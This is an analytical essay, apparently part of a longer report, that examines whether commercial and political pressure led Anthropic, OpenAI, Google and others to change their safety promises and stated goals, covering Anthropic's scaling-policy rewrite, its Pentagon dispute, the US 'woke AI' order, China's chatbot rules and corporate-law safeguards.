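The argument that money helps the mission can also justify almost any concession that brings in money. A developer can answer this objection by naming in advance a sacrifice it would make, such as delaying a model while competitors release theirs. Anthropic once made a promise of that kind.

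### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary policy for preventing catastrophes such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. The original version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. In that version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the relevant level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that this promise was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

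The promise changed in stages. The table compares the original with the last version before the rewrite (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), the rewrite (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), and a July 2026 revision.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Effect of competitors' conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever it could not meet the required safeguards | None, except in an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe |
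| 2.2, May 2025 | It would pause training of a model that needed stronger security until that security was in place | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones and posed a serious risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | For highly capable models, if it had a clear lead or if all relevant competitors had strong safety measures | Outside those two cases, it made no promise to pause |
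| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two cases, and it "would strongly consider pausing" in others | The same as in version 3.0 |

Anthropic therefore dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026 and kept a conditional one. This is a weakening under the test for classifying edits, because a developer that trained a dangerous model without adequate safeguards when a competitor was close behind would have broken the 2023 promise but could keep the 2026 one. The July wording adds an intention but no obligation. Anthropic (2026) had already explained in its log of changes in April that it was always free to pause and was only making this clearer.

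The 2025 version of Anthropic's promise included an exception, which Anthropic could use only if it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Reports that Anthropic simply abandoned a binding promise omit this exception. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors had none, but since the rewrite it begins with weaker promises about future models and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

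An earlier edit concerns money more directly. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". By May 2025 the closest promise was to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. Anthropic has since taken on computing bills of $70.7 billion for a single year. It could keep selling its existing models during a pause in training, but it might lose customers to competitors' newer models while still owing those bills.

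### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem, in which each party would be better off if all acted together but loses by acting alone. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that the highest level of protection against theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

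Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that he was mainly correcting design flaws. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds might have forced Anthropic to stop development, possibly for years, which would have been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

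The evidence from **timing** is mixed. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round on 12 February 2026 and the new policy on 24 February, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, which weakens the case that the round prompted it. However, Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the costly thresholds within two years, so the company gave up the promise as the time when it might have to keep it approached.

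**Conditions** offer no support for investor influence. Anthropic's published explanations and Karnofsky's account describe pressure from competitors, and neither mentions an investor who asked for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

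Brockman's journal is public, but internal documents on the rewrite are not, so Karnofsky's post is the closest substitute. He wrote it for publication and defends the change, so his remarks about design flaws deserve some caution. His admission about pressure is more credible because it reflects poorly on his employer. It also shows that commercial cost was already influencing risk assessments under the old policy, despite that policy's strict promise.

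Comparing companies with different funding also suggests that competition plays a part. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' help. Google DeepMind does not have to satisfy venture investors, so if its chief executive reaches the same conclusion, investors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Commercial pressure could still matter, because both companies sell to customers who could switch to a faster rival.

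**Rival explanations** matter most here, because a company can revise a policy in response to what it has honestly learned. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned that its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't establish that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. A policy that assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models was bound to work badly in those conditions.

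Anthropic had already considered competition in its 2023 policy. In a footnote, it rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models would make its own acceptable, in order to avoid a "race to the bottom". Karnofsky also writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent realisation. Ambiguous tests justify a new way of judging risk, but they are a weaker reason for dropping the pause, since a developer could respond to uncertainty by being more cautious.

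Another check is whether Anthropic's other edits made its policy stricter or looser. A developer that revises only to suit its business should rarely make its policy stricter. Since February 2026, Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees its mission, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports. It has also required itself to disclose when it removes material from the public versions. But it loosened the policy by guaranteeing access to the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. This mixed record fits learning better than steady loosening would, but Anthropic still gave up its most expensive promise.

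Karnofsky would rather people judged each revision on its merits and resisted only the bad ones than treated every revision as dishonourable. That is fair, but people had relied on the earlier promise. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* commented on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

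By Anthropic's own account, then, competitive pressure was a cause of the rewrite. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that explanation oversimplified but not wrong. Investor influence remains unproven. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic feared that falling behind would mean losing customers or losing influence on safety, since either fear would be a reason to carry on.

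The new policy describes a situation that would distinguish concern for safety from concern for revenue. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it has promised to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. With no competitor close behind, Anthropic would have a safety reason to wait and a financial reason to sell. However, the promise applies only if Anthropic itself judges that it has such a lead.

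### OpenAI's delayed stock market listing

OpenAI may be an example of financial pressure that failed. It filed confidentially in June 2026 for a possible initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, but in September Altman ruled out an IPO that year. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In another interview, published in October, he said the mission would come before the share price and OpenAI was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

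An IPO would have brought in capital and let existing investors and staff sell their shares more easily. By waiting, OpenAI also postponed the pressure that public shareholders can apply. Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later, so investors were willing to buy shares in a large AI developer despite the alarm about safety. On those facts, OpenAI appears to have passed up money for a reason connected with its stated goal.

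But a counter-case needs a funder who pushed for something and did not get it. Altman said that OpenAI felt no pressure to go public, and the company has long said it is in no hurry. If so, there was little pressure to resist. The delay also has a commercial explanation. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a company that sells shares during such a scare may get a worse price. OpenAI could avoid that by waiting, without making its products any safer.

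Altman's personal finances help his case a little. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI, only what he called a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment, so he has less to gain from an early listing than most chief executives would. Employees and investors with large stakes have more to gain, and they got him reinstated in 2023. The delay would be a proper test if there were evidence of when they wanted to sell and what OpenAI gave up by making them wait. A product that OpenAI held back on safety grounds while a competitor took the customers would be stronger evidence.

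## Testing whether political pressure caused the change

Political pressure sometimes leaves a public record of a demand that a developer refused, which commercial pressure rarely does. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and within a week the department had declared the company a risk to national security. Most cases are less clear because a company can do what a government wants before being asked.

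### How governments act on a developer's goals

Governments have four main ways to influence what a developer says its AI is for. The examples are invented and use the tutoring chatbot.

| Channel | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Everyone who offers the product must comply or face fines or closure | Parliament bans chatbots from writing pupils' homework |
| Procurement conditions | The government buys only from suppliers that accept its terms | The education ministry buys only chatbots that follow the national curriculum |
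| Threats and penalties | Officials punish a refusal, or hint that they might | A minister tells schools to drop every product of a company that criticised the curriculum |
| Mandates of public AI bodies | The government decides what its own experts test | A state institute stops testing whether chatbots help pupils learn |

Procurement conditions formally apply only to companies that want the government's business. In practice they can also affect other customers, because a developer that trains one main model for all its customers may change the answers they all get in order to satisfy one buyer. Public bodies usually cannot give developers orders, but a company has less reason to work on a problem that no outsider will test.

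The five tests for financial influence also apply to political pressure. Unlike investors, who put their conditions in private contracts, governments often publish theirs in laws, orders and court filings, so an investigator can compare those conditions with the developer's new wording.

Political pressure is hard to detect when a company expects a demand and complies before anyone makes it. An investigator will then find no demand, just as if politics had played no part. It helps to check whether developers that sell nothing to the government made the same change, and whether the company reverses it when a different party takes power. A published demand can also mislead, since officials sometimes ask for what a developer was already doing.

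### Google's exclusions on weapons and surveillance

Google's promise not to build AI weapons was itself a response to pressure from its own staff. In 2018 the company was analysing drone footage for the Pentagon under Project Maven. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and dozens resigned. Google published its AI principles that June.

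Before the change, Google's *AI Principles* listed four kinds of applications the company would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The weapons exclusion covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. Google also warned that the list might evolve.

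On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list and explained the change in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, which sets out three general tenets on innovation, responsibility and collaboration. Google deleted the exclusions on weapons and surveillance but kept softer versions of the other two. It still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the new principles also call for "appropriate human oversight".

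No official is on record as having asked for the change, but the timing looks suspicious. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the exclusions were still on Google's website on 30 January. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) connected the change to the attendance of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, at Donald Trump's inauguration ten days before that date. *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (Liedtke, 2025) reports that Google dropped some of those goals in the same week as it changed its AI pledge. In the case of the hiring goals, there was a published demand, because Trump had issued new rules for government contractors.

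Google explained the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead a global competition to develop it. Google also wanted companies and governments to create AI that "supports national security". This explanation is consistent with wanting the Pentagon as a customer, but it does not depend on who was president.

Google's rivals had changed their positions on military use first. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Anthropic dates its support for the US military to June 2024. Joe Biden was president at the time, so the Trump administration is less likely to have been the main cause of Google's change. Some politicians also opposed the change. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2025), members of Congress accused Google of reversing a key promise.

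The prospect of government business probably contributed to the change. There is no good evidence that the new administration demanded it, though Google may have acted early to please the administration.

The deletion had less effect than it might seem. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Google could have argued that the old list allowed this too, because the "principal purpose" of a general chatbot is not to injure anyone. Google also turned down a weapons project a year after it deleted its rule against weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that, two months before the Gemini deal and after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms.

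### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI's answers.

OpenAI already had a neutrality policy in May 2024, when it published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. OpenAI instructed the models to assume an objective point of view and not to try to change anyone's mind.

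Under the order, agencies may "procure only those LLMs" that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* describes the second, ideological neutrality, as barring developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, and notes possible exceptions for national security systems. Suppliers have money at stake because contracts can make them pay to decommission a model that breaks the rules.

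Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) presents its aim as reliable outputs free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that he directed suppliers to measure and disclose political bias in their models. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

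OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political neutrality after the order but before the guidance. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to heavily slanted. It estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers to users showed political bias. In November, Anthropic released a test of 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for similar help from opposing political positions. It scored its own Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

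Each company designed its own test and graded the answers with its own AI model. This supports a criticism Hickok (2026) made of the guidance, which lets suppliers evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts.

OpenAI had published the goal of neutrality 14 months before the order, so the order did not create it. The order probably helps explain why two competitors released measurements within five weeks of each other. The companies may have anticipated the guidance, or officials may have adopted a practice that the companies had begun. Neither publication shows whether the order changed what the models tell people. To find out, a researcher could put the same questions to model versions released before and after July 2025.

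One problem with demanding neutrality is that someone has to decide what counts as neutral. In this order, the buyer named one side's ideology as its main example of bias. A developer could try to satisfy that buyer by making its model more even-handed or by making it lean the other way.

### China's rules for generative AI

China uses law to control what chatbots tell the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites people to subvert the state. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

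A technical standard from February 2024 turned these values into numerical targets, and few governments have specified an operative objective so exactly. A developer must prepare at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse and show that it refuses at least 95% of them. The developer must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second requirement stops developers from meeting the first with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

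Researchers have little text from before the rules to compare with later text. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public about two weeks after the rules took effect. Researchers therefore have to compare Chinese models with foreign ones instead.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

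The Chinese models may instead have learned to avoid these subjects from an internet that the state had already censored, without anyone training them to do so. Pan and Xu checked this by also asking the questions in English, because English training text is much less censored. The Chinese models still held back more than the foreign ones, which suggests that their developers' choices mattered more than the data.

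State pressure very likely changed what these models say, and this is the best-measured of the four cases. But the study cannot isolate the effect of the 2023 rules, because Chinese internet companies were already liable for political content under older laws. A Chinese developer might have trained its chatbot to refuse the same questions even without the 2023 rules.

### New names for the safety institutes

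Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute after a summit on AI risk in November 2023, and each renamed its institute in 2025. In both cases, the government was changing the goals of its own organisation.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It said that the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change.

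The US change went further. In March 2025 WIRED reported that new instructions to the institute's outside research partners omitted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and prioritized reducing "ideological bias". In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre became the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. It was told to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome foreign regulation.

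Politics caused the US change almost by definition, since a minister in a new government made it and gave political reasons. The British case is less certain. Three days before announcing the new name, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, so some people suspected that it wanted to please the US government. But Britain also had domestic reasons for the change, and no published document links the new name to an American request.

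Developers may hardly notice a difference in the tests for weapons and hacking, which both institutes kept. But a company that promises unbiased AI now has less reason to expect either institute to check for bias.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the kind of counterexample that the evidence on money lacked. A powerful customer made a specific demand with a fixed deadline, and the company refused and suffered consequences.

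Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept that language by 27 February. Anthropic declined on 26 February.

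The penalties went well beyond a lost contract. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recorded that Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and that Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered Claude's removal from military systems within 180 days. Anthropic called the designation "historically reserved for US adversaries" and said no punishment would change its position.

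OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits before it signed. After a backlash, Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

Google's contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to comply. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Around a thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest, but the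 company went ahead. A larger petition in 2018 had helped to end Project Maven. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal forums where they used to organise.

The comparison suggests that Pentagon pressure can get most developers to accept its terms, though some might have accepted them without pressure. *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two academics, argues that Anthropic's governance made it harder for the company to give way.

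Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried in the New York Post. Yet in March, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. The first claim helps Anthropic prove harm in court, while the second was meant to reassure customers. Both could be true, because Hegseth's and Trump's orders were broader than the formal letter Amodei described, and nervous customers may leave even if no rule requires it.

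Refusing may also have brought Anthropic some business. Nolan reports that customers boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI signed its deal. Without figures for both effects, the refusal's net cost to Anthropic is hard to know. But the company could not have counted on a gain when it turned down its own government.

Anthropic's two limits were also narrow, and the company did not object to military work in general. It published its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy on the day Hegseth made his demand, but this was probably a coincidence, since the policy does not govern the uses he wanted.

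In an appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) explained that it is fighting two designations in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the company argues the government violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

| Government measure | Court | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- |
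| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law | Federal district court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin struck it down on 27 August 2026 |
| Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Same court | Judge Lin blocked both |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a 2018 procurement security law | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC | Three judges upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September 2026; Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

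The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, which matters most for causation. Lin found that the government had retaliated against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it dangerous, which was not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The appeals court's majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

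The Pentagon still treats Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In April, after an earlier pair of rulings had split the same way, MeriTalk explained that defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could keep using it. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018.

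*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. The company added that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that customers have left. It does describe how political pressure can become commercial pressure, because officials who cannot persuade Anthropic's managers can still hurt its sales by frightening customers. Anthropic has also been publicly listed since November, so a falling share price may give investors a reason to ask for a settlement.

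### Which demands are legitimate

Even if a government changed a developer's goal, it may have been right to do so. Elected governments have a better claim than company directors to decide what a powerful technology is for, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Pichai. If Anthropic can veto a military use because it thinks the use immoral, another developer could veto one because its owner dislikes the government. Trump made a version of this argument when, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, he accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government into letting it dictate military policy. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) emphasised the more practical point that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with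 essential operations.

The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If that is true, the dispute was about who decides how Claude may be used. A customer might reasonably insist on making that decision itself, but a supplier might just as reasonably ask why the customer won't put its intention in the contract.

An "any lawful use" standard is weak because the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can already buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. For now, a developer that defers to the law therefore leaves the decision about acceptable uses to the officials who will use the product.

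Governments can also misuse their power over suppliers. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that Congress meant supply chain powers to keep out foreign adversaries, "not to punish American companies for building safeguards into their technology". Anthropic warns more broadly in its request for a rehearing that other US companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

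Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) draws a useful distinction from Lin's ruling. A customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not use powers outside the transaction to punish the supplier for offering those terms. By that standard, the Pentagon was entitled to replace Claude with a competitor's model. Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside military work, is much harder to defend. The designation that the appeals court upheld falls in between, because it applies to contractors but only in their work for the Pentagon.

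The "woke AI" order falls on the acceptable side of the same line, because a developer can decline federal business and keep operating. The condition could still be partisan, depending on how officials apply it. A developer in China, by contrast, cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the public there without accepting the state's values.

### When a developer drafts the law

Developers also influence governments. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions.

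- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.
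- Independent evaluators would check models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.
- The law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and the reporting of incidents.

Critics compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He thought the draft read like Anthropic's "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

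Some of the draft has a more innocent explanation. The damage thresholds match those in California's AI laws, so Anthropic did not invent them to suit itself. The executive branch had also punished Anthropic seven months earlier, which gives the company an understandable reason to want a judge to approve any decision to block a model. That reason is hard to separate from the commercial one, because a court hearing would also make it easier to keep selling a model that officials wanted to block. After the criticism, Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite that part.

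The draft makes it harder to trace cause and effect later. If Congress passed a version of it and Anthropic then loosened a safety policy to match, the company could truthfully say it was following the law. An investigator would need to compare the statute with the October draft to see how much of the law Anthropic had written.

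## Checking what legally holds a developer to its goal

In February 2026, Anthropic could drop its general promise to pause because the promise was in the company's own policy, which it could rewrite. A legal safeguard is harder to escape because someone other than the managers can use it to hold the company to its stated goal. OpenAI and Anthropic have several such safeguards, including special shares, a trust and an agreement with a state attorney general. These vary a good deal in strength, and a company's own announcements don't reliably show which are strong.

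### Five questions to ask of any safeguard

1. What does it require? Directors can satisfy a duty to consider the public by talking about it before they vote. A ban on selling pupils' data gives them less room.
2. Who can enforce it? If only shareholders can go to court, a breach that makes shareholders richer may go unchallenged.
3. Who appoints the enforcers? A guardian who owes her seat to the chief executive has a reason not to annoy him.
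4. Who can remove it? A charter clause lasts only as long as the people with enough votes to delete it want to keep it.
5. Has it ever stopped a profitable act? Until it has, nobody knows how the people involved will behave when a lot of money is at stake.

Suppose the company behind the tutoring chatbot sets up a council of three teachers who can block any feature that leaves pupils worse at mathematics. The requirement is clear and the teachers own no shares, but if the chief executive picks them each year, he can replace anyone who objects. If a simple majority of shareholders can abolish the council, an investor who wants subscriptions to double can get rid of it with enough votes. A council that has blocked a popular homework feature deserves more trust than one that has approved everything for five years, although the second council may never have seen a harmful proposal.

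### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware's General Corporation Law. The law requires their directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A director meets this duty if her decision is informed, she has no personal interest in it, and some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A board that studied the safety evidence and then released a risky but lucrative model would probably have met the duty.

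The duty therefore mainly permits directors to consider the public's interest. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the value of this to ABC News using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price. That removes one cause of amoral drift, the belief that directors must maximise shareholder value, but the directors could still have chosen to sell after weighing both.

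A public benefit corporation must give its shareholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, the relevant facts and an assessment. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its own rules require it. Anthropic has promised to publish a report every year, beginning with its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

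Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. A pupil harmed by a chatbot might have a claim under consumer law but could not bring this one. Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. In a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Listing on a stock exchange has therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. Before the sale, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion. At that value, a 2% stake would cost $30 billion, but a shareholder can now sue with $2 million in shares. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the 2% rule still applies there. Easier lawsuits may not favour the mission, because shareholders' financial interests are also part of the balance, and an investor could sue directors for giving them too little weight. A shareholder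 who sued to defend the public benefit would be paying for a case that might reduce the value of her shares.

Since 2020, Delaware has let a company give up its public benefit status by a simple majority of the voting power, if the board proposes it and the certificate of incorporation doesn't require a larger majority. Few large companies have tested any of this. The publicly traded public benefit corporations that ABC News names are the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

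### OpenAI's Foundation and the 2025 memorandum

OpenAI's second safeguard is that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business. The Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the public benefit corporation. Because the Foundation is a charity, state attorneys general can enforce its purpose on the public's behalf, which gave them leverage over the 2025 restructuring. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that set out the conditions on which he would not object to the restructuring. Four of these conditions matter most here.

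- On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission and must leave shareholders' returns out of it.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and can halt its release.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the business.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who do not sit on the board of the business.

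The condition on safety decisions is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty because it bars directors from weighing money. Someone still has to decide which decisions concern safety. Decisions about a model that could help make a weapon plainly do, but directors might treat decisions about a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking all night as ordinary product decisions.

Unlike a shareholder, the attorney general gains nothing from OpenAI's sales, which makes him a better enforcer in that respect. In May 2025, after talks with him and his counterpart in Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. No other legal safeguard at the three developers has so clearly changed a commercial plan. But he has many other duties, he depends on OpenAI for much of his information, and his successor may care less.

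The Foundation's directors are less independent. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied these arrangements with doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, thinks Sam Altman selected the current board himself (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Fried does not expect the directors to do "anything crazy" soon, but he thinks they are hardly more constrained than the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. He also said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

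Private citizens have had less success than the attorneys general. In *Musk v. Altman*, the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had betrayed a charitable purpose. The verdict therefore does not establish that the restructuring was proper, or that Musk proved his case and lost on a technicality. The outcome does show that the time limit for a private suit can run out before an outsider has the documents needed to prove a breach.

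### The memorandum after one year

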